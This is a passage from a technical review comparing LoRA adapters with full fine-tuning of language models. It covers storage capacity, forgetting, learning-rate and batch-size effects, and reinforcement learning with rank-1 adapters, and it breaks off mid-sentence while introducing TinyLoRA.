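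In Tan and colleagues' measurements, capacity per parameter rises with rank. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also finds that higher-rank adapters store more in total, but that lower-rank adapters can store more per parameter. The results may differ because Tan and colleagues kept adding data until each adapter was full. A large adapter trained on a small set of facts has unused capacity, which lowers the amount it stores per parameter.

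There are two reasons for caution in applying these figures to ordinary fine-tuning. First, the rank-1 adapter on the 0.5-billion-parameter model had been trained on each sequence about 320 times when it reached 2.2 bits per parameter, while a typical fine-tuning run goes through its dataset once or a few times. Second, an adapter's capacity to store random data barely depends on what the frozen model knows, whereas how easily a model learns to program or solve equations surely does. Tan and colleagues attached a rank-16 adapter to a randomly initialized network and also trained a single number that scales the network's outputs. The adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than the 2.96 it stored in a pretrained network with the same addition.

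### Where low ranks fall behind

Thinking Machines Lab tested when adapters run out of capacity in practice by training Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on Tulu3, a dataset of instructions and responses, and on part of OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. It trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 and compared them with full fine-tuning. The lab tried several learning rates at each rank and, for each training step, plotted the lowest loss any of them had reached.

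Full fine-tuning and high-rank adapters follow nearly the same loss curve on both datasets. Their loss falls linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the steps lowers it by the same amount. Lower-rank adapters follow this line at first, but then their loss falls more slowly. The higher the rank, the later this slowdown begins.

This is roughly what we would expect if adapters were filling up. But the lab did not test whether each rank falls behind at the number of tokens the count implies, and it says it can't yet make accurate forecasts. The curves would also look similar if low ranks learned more slowly for another reason, such as useful weight changes needing more directions as training goes on. Small differences between curves also mean little. On a 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank adapters did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on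 the other, which the lab thinks may be random variation.

An earlier study by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, had found larger gaps. They trained Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on either code or maths. For continued pretraining they used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or of mathematical web pages. For supervised fine-tuning they used 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers, or 103 million tokens of maths problems with solutions. They put adapters on all the matrices in every layer and tried a range of learning rates for each method. The code scores below are the share of HumanEval's 164 programming problems that the model solves on a single attempt. The maths scores are the share of GSM8K's grade-school word problems that it solves.

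| Training data | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, 20 billion tokens | 0.162 | 0.196 | 0.224 | 0.263 |
| Maths web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | 0.165 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.293 |
| Programming questions, 73 million tokens | 0.358 | 0.417 | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| Maths problems, 103 million tokens | 0.580 | 0.624 | 0.634 | 0.642 |

These are the best scores at any training length, except those for ranks 16 and 64 on programming questions, which are from the fourth epoch.

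In continued pretraining, no adapter matches full fine-tuning. A rank-256 adapter needs all 20 billion tokens of code to reach a score of 0.224, while full fine-tuning reaches 0.218 with 4 billion. On maths web pages, it never reaches the 0.224 that full fine-tuning achieves after 4 billion tokens.

In supervised fine-tuning, a rank-256 adapter can roughly match full fine-tuning. On programming questions, the adapter scores 0.498 after four epochs, while full fine-tuning scores 0.497 after eight. But full fine-tuning was still ahead on first attempts when Biderman and colleagues sampled more varied answers. On maths problems, the adapter scores slightly lower after eight epochs than full fine-tuning does after two.

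### Testing the count on Llama-2-7B

These results allow a check of the capacity count. At 2 bits per parameter, the three adapters on Llama-2-7B can hold:

| Rank | Parameters | Capacity in bits | Tokens at 1 bit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 million | 80 million | 80 million |
| 64 | 160 million | 320 million | 320 million |
| 256 | 640 million | 1.28 billion | 1.28 billion |

The prediction is right for continued pretraining. Twenty billion tokens are about 16 times what rank 256 can hold, and rank 256 falls well short of full fine-tuning. But exceeding the estimated capacity evidently does not stop a model from learning. By the same count, full fine-tuning should also have run out of room. Allen-Zhu and Li put the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model at 14 billion bits, less than the description length of 20 billion tokens, and Llama-2-7B had already stored a great deal during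 its original training. Yet between 16 and 20 billion tokens of full fine-tuning, its HumanEval score rose from 0.255 to 0.263 and its maths score from 0.283 to 0.293. Rank 64 also kept improving on code long after it had seen 320 million tokens, from 0.146 at half a billion to 0.196 at 20 billion.

The supervised results are harder to reconcile with the count. Rank 16 should have just enough room for the 73 million tokens of programming questions, and rank 64 should have room for more than four times as many. Yet at the fourth epoch rank 64 scored 0.417 and rank 256 scored 0.498, a difference of about 13 of the 164 problems. The study trained only one model per setting, so chance may explain part of the difference, but higher ranks scored better on this dataset from the first epoch onward.

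The count could still be right if an adapter stores much less than 2 bits per parameter after only four passes through the data. If rank 64 was too small for 73 million bits and rank 256 was large enough, capacity was between 0.11 and 0.46 bits per parameter. But on maths problems, rank 64 came within 0.018 of full fine-tuning with 103 million tokens, which would require at least 0.64 bits per parameter. A lower number of bits per token in the maths data could explain this discrepancy, and is plausible because the dataset consists largely of reworded versions of the same problems.

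The count has two adjustable numbers, so it can fit almost any result after the fact. To predict a result, a researcher would need to measure both the dataset's first-epoch loss and the adapter's capacity at the planned length of training. The loss would still include unpredictable details that the model doesn't need to store. Excluding them reduces the room the dataset needs, which makes it even harder to attribute the shortfall of rank 64 to storage. Biderman and colleagues suggest instead that rank 64 was nearly enough for maths but not for code because English maths problems are closer to what the model saw in its original training. On that view, the rank an adapter needs depends on how much the model has to change, which the number of tokens does not measure.

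Tan and colleagues also measured how much of an adapter's capacity supervised fine-tuning uses. They trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions, which raised accuracy from 77% to about 95%. They then compared how well it predicted the training answers and unseen answers. After correcting for differences between the two sets of problems, they found that the adapter held about 193 bits specific to its training examples, compared with a capacity of several million bits. This excludes what the adapter stored about addition in general, but the model could already add correctly most of the time, so it probably had little left to learn.

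In this experiment, the same adapter trained with GRPO to the same accuracy held about 57 bits specific to the examples. Supervised training stored about three times as much, but both amounts were negligible next to the adapter's size.

### Forgetting

Training on a new domain can make a model worse at other tasks. Biderman and colleagues measured this by averaging scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense, language understanding and school science. After 20 billion tokens of code, the average was 0.635 for rank 16, 0.617 for rank 256 and 0.545 for full fine-tuning. After 16 epochs of programming questions, it was 0.609 for rank 16, 0.517 for rank 256 and 0.414 for full fine-tuning.

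A model that has learned less might also forget less, so it is more useful to compare models that have learned the same amount. The rank-256 adapter that scored 0.498 on HumanEval, a programming test, averaged 0.631 on the three tests of general ability. Full fine-tuning had forgotten far more at the checkpoint that scored 0.497 on HumanEval, where its average was 0.446. Part of the reason is that full fine-tuning took eight epochs to reach this score and the adapter took four, but the average for full fine-tuning had already fallen to 0.512 at four epochs.

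Low-rank adapters show no such advantage in mathematics. When trained on maths problems, a rank-256 adapter forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning (0.567 and 0.559 respectively after 16 epochs). When trained on maths web pages, neither forgot much. Biderman and colleagues judge that, for a given maths score, full fine-tuning offers the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

Two ordinary ways of restraining training, weight decay (which pulls weights toward zero) and dropout (which disables random parts of the network during training), made little difference to how much full fine-tuning forgot. The rank-256 adapter learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. It also produced more varied programs than full fine-tuning did, though less varied than the original model's. An adapter can therefore match full fine-tuning on the trained task and still produce a noticeably different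 model.

### Facts

Counting bits works best for facts, because the model cannot work them out from what it already knows. Tan and colleagues planted secrets in a training set, such as a random eight-digit identifier for an invented user. Each identifier contains 26.4 bits. After three passes over the dataset, supervised training had stored 4.5 of these bits if the identifier appeared once in it, 18.9 if it appeared four times and 23.8 if it appeared 16 times. The adapter had ample room in every case, so the number of repetitions limited how much it stored.

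GRPO stored none of the secrets. A model that has not been trained on an eight-digit identifier will almost never generate it, so it will almost never be rewarded for doing so. GRPO barely raised the probability of even the two-digit codes, which the model occasionally generated. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore store information in an adapter that reinforcement learning with the same adapter cannot.

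Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, examined how learning new facts through an adapter affects the rest of a model's knowledge. They trained a rank-1 adapter for ten epochs on the answers to questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never answered correctly, adapting only the feed-forward matrices. The adapter learned 500 new facts completely and 3,000 with 98% reliability.

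They then tested each model on about 21,000 questions and sorted them by whether the model always, sometimes or never answered correctly. With ten new facts, 24.5% of the questions moved to a worse category and 2.1% to a better one. With 3,000 new facts, 23.5% got worse and 22.2% got better, but the 3,000 trained facts made up 14% of the test. The original model declined to answer 15% of the questions, and after learning ten facts it declined none. Its most frequent answer became "Alençon", which it gave 9,393 times, whereas the original model gave no answer more than 661 times. Scores also fell on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

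None of this damage comes from a lack of capacity. At rank 1, an adapter on the feed-forward matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has 1.77 million trainable parameters, enough to store about 3.5 million bits. The original model gave about 48,000 different answers in the test, so specifying one takes less than 16 bits. Three thousand facts therefore need about 47,000 bits, little more than 1% of the capacity, and ten facts about 160. The damage was also no worse with 3,000 facts than with ten.

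A more likely cause is that training on ten questions does not penalize changes that also affect the answers to thousands of others. Adding ten known facts for each of the 3,000 new ones reduced the share of questions the model answered worse to 14.9%, but the adapter then learned only 48% of the new facts in the same number of epochs. Pletenev and colleagues did not compare adapters with full fine-tuning, so their results do not show that adapters do more harm.

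### Style

Changing how a model talks seems to require less adapter capacity. Biderman and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on Tülu-v2-mix, which contains about 326,000 conversations and worked problems on many subjects. They measured conversational quality with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades the model's replies to 80 two-part questions out of 10. The original model scored 2.74. A rank-16 adapter reached 5.997 at its best and full fine-tuning reached 5.862, a difference well within the noise of such a small test.

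The same models differed more on maths problems. Rank 16 scored at most 0.280 on GSM8K, compared with 0.324 for full fine-tuning and 0.335 for rank 256. So after training on a single dataset, a rank-16 adapter was good enough for conversation but not for mathematics, and measuring only chat quality would have suggested that rank makes no difference.

Harbola and Purwar (2025), in *KnowSLM*, found a similar split on Llama 3.3 70B, although their evidence is weaker. They trained adapters on a few hundred to a few thousand synthetic dialogues, some about recent events and some in a poetic style. With the smaller datasets, the models picked up the intended tone but learned little new information, and raising the rank to 64 did not help. At that rank the adapter had 828 million parameters for 520 dialogues, so a lack of capacity was not the obstacle. A larger dataset of 7,000 records produced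 clear improvements. The conclusions rely on a language model's judgments on small sets of prompts, and the study did not include full fine-tuning for comparison.

### Procedures

The largest gap on a small dataset comes from Dennis and colleagues, who trained models to follow multi-step procedures defined by flowcharts. An agent that books travel, for example, has to collect the customer's preferences, offer destinations, go back if the customer is unhappy, and confirm the booking only when nothing is missing. The team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write dialogues that follow paths through the flowchart and trained on the dialogues alone, so the trained models had to infer the procedure from examples.

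They compared adapters with full fine-tuning on travel booking, technical support for the video-call software Zoom, and insurance claims. The first two flowcharts have 14 steps and the third has 55. Each trained model then handled 200 conversations with a simulated customer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the results from 1 to 5, and GPT-4.1 graded them again as a check. For carrying out the task correctly, the average grades were:

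| Procedure | Judge | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel (3B model) | Claude | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Travel (3B model) | GPT-4.1 | 3.64 | 3.10 | 4.32 |
| Zoom support (8B model) | Claude | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Zoom support (8B model) | GPT-4.1 | 4.34 | 4.43 | 4.56 |
| Insurance (8B model) | Claude | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |
| Insurance (8B model) | GPT-4.1 | 3.15 | 3.33 | 4.17 |

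Full fine-tuning outperformed the adapters at every rank and with both judges, though the gaps were much smaller when GPT-4.1 was the judge. On travel booking, ranks 16 and 64 did no better than rank 32. The adapters finished at least 95% of the travel conversations, but often by skipping steps or leaving out required information.

A lack of storage capacity does not explain these failures. On the 3-billion-parameter model, a rank-16 adapter has 13 million parameters and can store about 26 million bits. The travel dataset has 1,912 dialogues, which would have to average more than 13,000 tokens each to fill the adapter. The dialogues follow paths of 4 to 17 turns, so they are almost certainly much shorter than that.

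The adapters also predicted text better than full fine-tuning did. The rank-32 adapter's lowest loss on unseen travel dialogues was 0.81, compared with 0.89 for full fine-tuning. Dennis and colleagues conclude that it learned the surface features of the dialogues but not the underlying procedure. Log loss could easily miss this difference. It averages over all tokens, most of which concern wording, while the choice of the next step may depend on only a few. It also measures predictions that follow a correct dialogue, whereas in a live conversation the model has to continue from its own mistakes. The sweeps on Tulu3 and OpenThoughts3 measured only log loss, so by themselves they cannot rule out a similar gap in behavior.

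But the experiment may have put adapters at a disadvantage. Dennis and colleagues used the same learning rate for all of them. For full fine-tuning, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on unseen dialogues. They list the travel adapters as trained for 20 epochs, although the rank-32 adapter's loss began to rise after the third. If they tested the adapters after all 20 epochs, overfitting could explain some of the gap, and also the decline at higher ranks. All the models belong to the Qwen family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training dialogues, played the customer and was the main judge. The result is a reason to test adapters on behavior as well as loss, but it does not show that they can't learn procedures.

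### The rank of full updates

Dennis and colleagues attribute the failure to rank itself. They subtracted the original weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and used singular value decomposition to split each difference into rank-1 pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. They call the sum of an update's squared entries its energy. The first $r$ pieces capture as much of this energy as any rank-$r$ matrix can. On travel booking, the first 16 pieces hold 16.6% of the energy on average, and the first 128 hold 42.5%. The average effective rank, a measure of how many directions the update uses, is 888. In the feed-forward matrices it exceeds 1,300, out of a possible 2,048.

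Biderman and colleagues had found the same pattern in continued pretraining on code. In one 4,096-by-4,096 attention matrix of Llama-2-7B, capturing 90% of the update took more than 1,500 directions. After 250 million tokens, updates already had ranks 10 to 100 times those of typical adapters, and the ranks increased with further training.

Dennis and colleagues infer from this that a rank-128 adapter would fall short with any optimizer or learning rate, since it would still miss more than half of the update. This assumes that the adapter has to copy the weights that full fine-tuning found, but it only has to produce the same behavior, and some of the update's energy may do nothing for the task. Biderman and colleagues showed that adding small random noise to a matrix produces a change with a similar spread of directions. If 16 directions contained everything useful and the rest were noise,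 a rank-16 adapter could match full fine-tuning while capturing only a small part of the energy. Biderman and colleagues therefore caution that high-rank updates show which solutions full fine-tuning tends to find, and do not rule out low-rank ones.

The travel results count against the energy explanation. Going from rank 32 to rank 128 nearly doubles the share of the update that an adapter could capture, from 22.1% to 42.5%, yet the grade for task success fell from 2.54 to 2.10. A more direct test, which Dennis and colleagues do not report, would be to keep only the first 128 components of the full update and run the resulting model on the same conversations. If it still followed the procedure, that would show that a rank-128 solution exists and that the adapters failed because of how they were trained.

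## Training settings that decide the comparison

An adapter trained at the best learning rate for full fine-tuning will usually look worse than it is. The learning rate sets how far each optimizer step moves the trained parameters. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for adapters is about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The comparison also depends on which layers have adapters and on the batch size, which is the number of examples behind each step. A gap between the two methods is weak evidence about rank until researchers have ruled out these settings as the cause.

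### How much the learning rate matters

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, trained rank-128 adapters on Gemma-3-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model from Google, using 100,000 worked maths problems. For some of the rates they tried, the average accuracy on two maths tests, in percent, was:

| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
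| 0.00006 | 15.5 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| 0.0002 | 20.0 | 17.5 | 15.9 |
| 0.0006 | 18.0 | 20.5 | 19.6 |
| 0.0011 | 11.7 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| 0.002 | 1.5 | 13.3 | 17.0 |

At a batch size of 64, the best learning rate gives 20.5%, and a rate ten times lower gives 13.2%. Someone who copied the lower rate from a full fine-tuning recipe could easily blame the 7-point gap on the adapter's rank. Using one learning rate for every batch size also distorts the comparison between them. Small batches seem clearly better at 0.0002, and large ones do at 0.0011. All three batch sizes score within half a point of each other when each uses its best rate.

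Many studies do not tune these settings. Lee and colleagues checked 64 papers on modified versions of LoRA and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. Only one tuned learning rate, batch size and rank together. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), one modified version beat plain LoRA on grade-school maths by 64.1% to 52.8% at a learning rate of 0.000001. At 0.0001, plain LoRA scored 75.5% and the best modified version 75.6%. Both studies compare adapters only with other adapters, but using a single untuned learning rate can also create a false gap between adapters and full fine-tuning.

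This may have happened in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. With learning rates chosen in advance, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and the adapter 82.6%, averaged over 15 runs each. A search then showed that both rates were four times too high. Correcting them raised the adapter's score on validation data by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. The adapter's improvement is larger than the original 2-point gap, so the gap may not reflect a real difference between the methods. The adapter's learning rate was 10 times full fine-tuning's both before and after the search, so using the right ratio does not replace a search.

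### Whether the ratio is always ten

Thinking Machines Lab swept learning rates for low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning on 14 Llama and Qwen models, all trained on Tulu3. It then fitted a formula that predicts the best rate from a model's width, and found that the best rate for adapters was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The lab has no adequate theory for this ratio. It tried to derive one and got the width divided by $2\alpha$, which is 64 for Llama-3.1-8B and does not match the measurements.

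In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found that the best learning rate for adapters was typically about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. They work at Baseten, which fine-tunes models for customers, and tested nine models on four customer datasets. The best rate for adapters was about 0.001 at every model size, compared with about 0.00003 for full fine-tuning. But they tried rates roughly a factor of three apart, so they could find a ratio of 10 or 33 but nothing in between. Their runs were also short, with one pass over 5,000 examples (312 steps at a batch size of 16, or 78 at 64), and Thinking Machines Lab found a higher ratio in short runs too. O'Neill and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually during training, whereas Thinking Machines Lab kept it constant.

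O'Neill and colleagues tuned both methods and found that full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower validation loss in all 72 matched comparisons. The differences were small, and rank-64 adapters achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The comparisons are not independent because they share models and datasets, but their consistency suggests that adapters have a slight but real disadvantage on these tasks.

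A poorly chosen learning rate can also hurt full fine-tuning. On a model with 80 billion parameters, the Baseten team first used a rate of 0.0001 for full fine-tuning, 2.6 times what their own rule recommended. Full fine-tuning came within 0.003 nats of the adapter's loss only after they lowered the rate to 0.00004.

### Why rank barely changes the best rate

The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ rank-1 pieces, each made from one column $b_i$ of $B$ and the matching row $a_i$ of $A$. The adapter therefore adds

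$$\frac{\alpha}{r}BA = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i$$

Every row starts with random values from the same distribution, and every column starts at zero, so after one step each piece has the same expected value at any rank. Adding $r$ pieces and dividing by $r$ gives their mean, whose expected value does not depend on $r$. The first update is noisier at rank 16 than at rank 256 because it averages fewer random pieces. This argument relies on Adam, which rescales gradients. With plain gradient descent, the factor $1/r$ would also shrink the gradients, and the update would get smaller as rank increased.

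In Thinking Machines Lab's runs, the early learning curves were so similar across ranks that the team worried a bug was making the program ignore the rank setting. In longer runs, the best learning rate varied by a factor of less than two between ranks 4 and 512, and it was somewhat lower at rank 1.

Some implementations leave out the factor $1/r$, and the best learning rate then depends on rank. The theory in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* predicts that it is inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, so a rank-256 adapter needs one-eighth the rate of a rank-4 adapter. The study's sweeps on language and image models broadly agree. A researcher who used the same rate at every rank could find that high ranks do worse and wrongly conclude that extra capacity does not help.

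The scale $\alpha$ matters for the same reason. With Adam, doubling $\alpha$ has the same effect as doubling the learning rate of $B$, so a published learning rate is hard to interpret without $\alpha$. Thinking Machines Lab used $\alpha = 32$ at every rank, while Lee and colleagues set $\alpha$ equal to the rank.

The theory also predicts that the ratio grows with model width. The best rate should fall in inverse proportion to width for full fine-tuning, but only in inverse proportion to the square root of width for adapters with the usual initialization, so the ratio should double when a model is four times as wide. Thinking Machines Lab's fit showed no such increase. Given this disagreement, neither the theory nor the fit is reliable enough to set the rate for a new model without a sweep.

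### Why short runs need a higher rate

If $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ are the changes that one small step makes to the two matrices, their product changes by approximately

$$\Delta(BA) \approx \Delta B \cdot A + B \cdot \Delta A$$

$B$ starts at zero, so at first changes to $A$ have no effect on the model. As $B$ grows, a step of the same size in $A$ changes the output more. The effective learning rate therefore rises during training even if the nominal rate is constant. By the end of Thinking Machines Lab's full runs on Tulu3 and OpenThoughts3, $B$ had become larger than $A$, measured by how much each matrix can stretch a vector.

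A short adapter run ends before the effective learning rate has risen much, so it needs a higher nominal rate. For runs of less than about 100 steps, Thinking Machines Lab suggests about 15 times the learning rate used for full fine-tuning, but describes the evidence as anecdotal. Small pilot experiments are often this short, so using the standard ratio in them may undertrain the adapter.

### Learning rates in reinforcement learning

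*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks* also includes GRPO runs on Llama-3.1-8B with 500 grade-school maths problems. The adapters had ranks from 1 to 256 and covered only the feed-forward matrices. With the factor $1/r$ and the usual initialization, the best learning rate was nearly the same at every rank. With random values in $B$ and zeros in $A$, the best rate matched that of full fine-tuning, so the tenfold ratio depends on the initialization. Each setting had one random seed, and the test set had 50 problems, so these runs cannot detect small differences between ranks.

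The range of usable learning rates can be narrow. Full fine-tuning and a rank-256 adapter both improved steadily at a rate of about 0.000004. At four times that rate, the reward fell to near zero for both, and the models kept writing until they reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. In one example, the fully fine-tuned model repeated the word "total" over and over. A sweep that changes the rate tenfold at each step could miss the usable range.

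The study found that overly low learning rates also reduced the final reward substantially, whereas in supervised fine-tuning they mainly slow learning. Thinking Machines Lab found that in reinforcement learning, adapters tolerate a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning does, so an experiment with one or two arbitrary rates could favor adapters.

A match between the methods also needs a learning-rate sweep to be convincing. Hugging Face reports that a rank-1 adapter on the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 matched full fine-tuning over 500 steps of GRPO. It lists only one learning rate for each method, 0.00001 for the adapter and 0.000001 for full fine-tuning. The result supports the tenfold rule as a starting point, but full fine-tuning might have done better at another rate.

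### Which layers need adapters

Hu and colleagues recommended putting adapters only on the attention matrices, and many later studies did so. Thinking Machines Lab found that this works much worse than putting adapters on the feed-forward matrices, and that adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones brings no further benefit. The pattern held in supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B and of a Qwen3 model whose feed-forward layers are divided into many smaller networks, called experts, each with its own adapter. It also held on a small reasoning dataset and in reinforcement learning on MATH.

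On Llama-3.1-8B, feed-forward adapters of rank 128 did better than attention-only adapters of rank 256, even though they have about the same number of parameters (0.24 billion and 0.25 billion). The number of parameters therefore does not explain the difference.

Thinking Machines Lab offers a possible explanation based on the neural tangent kernel, a table that shows how training on one token affects the model's predictions for others. Suppose a small training step makes token $i$ more likely. Whether token $j$ also becomes more likely depends on how well the gradients for the two tokens align, which their dot product measures:

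$$K(i,j) = g_i \cdot g_j$$

When fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, this table largely determines what the model learns. The dot product sums contributions from every trained parameter, so layers with more parameters tend to have more influence. The feed-forward matrices hold about 81% of the weights in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Attention-only training leaves out their contribution to the table, which changes what the model learns.

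Adapters on all layers approximately preserve the table. At the start of training, the gradient for $B$ is the full gradient after a random projection through $A$, and random projections roughly preserve dot products. The approximation is poorer at low ranks. This account therefore explains the importance of layer choice better than it explains why rank 1 can be enough.

### Batch size

Thinking Machines Lab compared adapters with full fine-tuning at different batch sizes, using 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3. At a batch size of 32, the adapter's loss was slightly higher, and the gap shrank during training. With larger batches, the gap was wider and persisted. Raising the rank did not narrow it, so the lab suspects that the product $BA$ is harder to optimize than a full matrix. Both methods reached their best loss with small batches, so a researcher can avoid most of the gap by using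 them.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, also found that rank makes little difference. They trained Llama-2-7B on 100,000 maths examples. Even when they tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size, batch size could change accuracy by more than 10 points, and the pattern was similar for ranks from 32 to 256. Larger datasets tolerated larger batches, and the smallest batch was not always the best.

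Large batches do worse partly because they allow fewer steps. One pass through 10,000 examples takes 312 steps at a batch size of 32 but only 39 at 256, which gives $B$ little time to grow. In runs with a fixed number of steps, Lee and Lee found that batch size still mattered, although they could not rule out step count as part of the cause. They did not test full fine-tuning, so the evidence that large batches hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning comes mainly from Thinking Machines Lab's supervised experiment.

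### What a fair comparison needs

If computing time is limited, the learning rate should come first. In the Gemma runs, the best batch size at a fixed rate of 0.00002 gave only 11.2%, while the best rate gave at least 20% at all three batch sizes. A fair comparison should:

- sweep the learning rate separately for each method, in steps of two or three, until results get worse on both sides of the best rate;
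- repeat the sweep at each rank, and report $\alpha$, the initialization and the learning-rate schedule;
- put adapters on all layers, or at least on the feed-forward matrices, and report the number of trained parameters;
- include a small batch size, and report the number of steps as well as the number of examples;
- choose checkpoints by the same rule for both methods, and test behavior as well as loss;
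- repeat the best settings with several random seeds.

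## Reinforcement learning with rank-1 and smaller adapters

Rank-1 adapters have matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on maths problems when researchers tuned the learning rate for both methods. The main evidence comes from Thinking Machines Lab, and the independent reproductions so far are smaller or less carefully tuned. Some Qwen models improve when training changes only 13 parameters, but that finding depends strongly on the model and on how researchers measure accuracy.

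### The evidence for rank 1

Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on MATH, rewarding correct final answers. It tried a range of learning rates for full fine-tuning and for adapters of different ranks. At their best learning rates, the adapters matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning, even at rank 1. The lab notes that reinforcement-learning runs are noisy, which limits how precisely they can be compared. It does not say how large the noise is, so a real difference of a point or two could have gone unnoticed.

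A larger experiment used Qwen3-8B-Base and DeepMath, a dataset of about 103,000 problems that are generally harder than those in MATH. With the best learning rate for each setting, training progressed almost identically for full fine-tuning and for adapters of every rank. The models also scored similarly on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two mathematics competitions whose problems were not in the training set. With both kinds of training, answers grew longer and the models backtracked and checked their own work. Adapters therefore seem to develop the same general style of reasoning, although similar length is only a rough sign of this. The lab capped answers at 8,192 tokens to save time, so the runs do not show whether the match would hold for much longer reasoning.

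Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, a service that trains adapters for customers, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Hugging Face reproduced the result on a smaller scale, with the rank-1 run on SmolLM3 described earlier, but reported only the reward on training problems, not accuracy on new ones.

In two sweeps that compared ranks with each other, higher ranks brought no benefit. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 79.29% on hard DeepMath problems at both rank 1 and rank 4, and between 73% and 78% at ranks 8 to 64, though training collapsed at rank 128. These results come from a single random seed. In *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026), the average reward on GSM8K stayed between 0.824 and 0.844 for ranks 8 to 128. That method also trains on a teacher model's probabilities, so this sweep is not a pure test of learning from rewards.

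*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether an adapter can reproduce what a model has already learned through reinforcement learning (RL). It used four pairs of models, each made up of a base model and an RL-trained version of it. For each pair, it attached a rank-32 adapter to the base model's attention matrices and trained the adapter on 100 problems to imitate the RL-trained model's probabilities. In all four pairs, the base model with its adapter matched the RL-trained model's accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a 500-problem test set. A rank-32 adapter can therefore express the improvement, but the experiment does not show that RL alone would find the same solution.

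### Where higher ranks learned faster

The results are less favorable in kalomaze, in *RL Learning with LoRA*, a write-up of experiments with Prime Intellect's open-source training library, prime-rl. The tasks were:

- **Sorting names.** Over several turns, Qwen3-4B-Instruct keeps an alphabetical list and marks new entries. A rank-1 adapter learned this well, with full fine-tuning slightly ahead.
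- **Unscrambling text.** The same model puts shuffled steps back into a sensible order and earns a reward only if the whole order is right. Ranks 1 and 4 were clearly behind ranks 16 and 64 after 100 steps, but their rewards were still rising.
- **Mathematical reasoning.** A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, already trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, solves problems in up to 8,192 tokens. The gaps between neighboring ranks were larger here.

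This result appears to contradict the finding that rank makes no difference, but the lower ranks may have fallen behind because their effective learning rate was too low. To keep gradients about the same size at every rank, kalomaze scaled the adapters by $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$ instead of $\alpha/r$. Adam already corrects for gradient size, so if the runs used Adam, as is usual, this scaling made the early updates about eight times as large at rank 64 as at rank 1, since $\sqrt{64} = 8$. The write-up does not include a separate learning-rate sweep for each rank, which would settle the question.

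### Tina

Several months before Thinking Machines Lab published its essay, a team at the University of Southern California had already found that adapters could compete with full fine-tuning at very low cost. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning examples from R1. Other groups had already applied full-parameter reinforcement learning to the same model and published their data. Wang and colleagues repeated five of these projects with adapters, on two Nvidia L40S GPUs. The average scores on six maths and science tests, in percent, were:

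| Project repeated | Full fine-tuning | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| STILL-3 | 44.86 | 48.16 |
| DeepScaleR | 48.74 | 48.38 |
| Open-RS1 | 44.47 | 48.56 |
| Open-RS2 | 41.60 | 50.60 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.06 | 49.45 |

The original model scored 41.18. Training and testing the best adapter cost about \$9, and all the experiments together cost \$526.

These results do not show that adapters are better than full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested several checkpoints of each adapter and reported the one that scored highest on these same tests, while each fully fine-tuned model was a single published version. The adapters' largest lead, on Open-RS2, is over a fully fine-tuned model that had barely improved on the original.

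Chance also has a large effect on the scores. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and in a separate comparison of ranks, the model scored 20.00% on it at rank 64 and 46.67% at rank 32. This eight-problem difference alone shifts the six-test average by 4.4 points. The averages for ranks 4 to 64 all fell between 46.95 and 48.92, with no clear trend. Wang and colleagues did not tune their settings or test rank 1, so *Tina* mainly shows that useful reinforcement learning with adapters is affordable.

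### How TinyLoRA works

An ordinary rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-7B has about 2.5 million parameters. Morris and colleagues went far below this with a method they call TinyLoRA, which changes each frozen matrix $W$ as follows:

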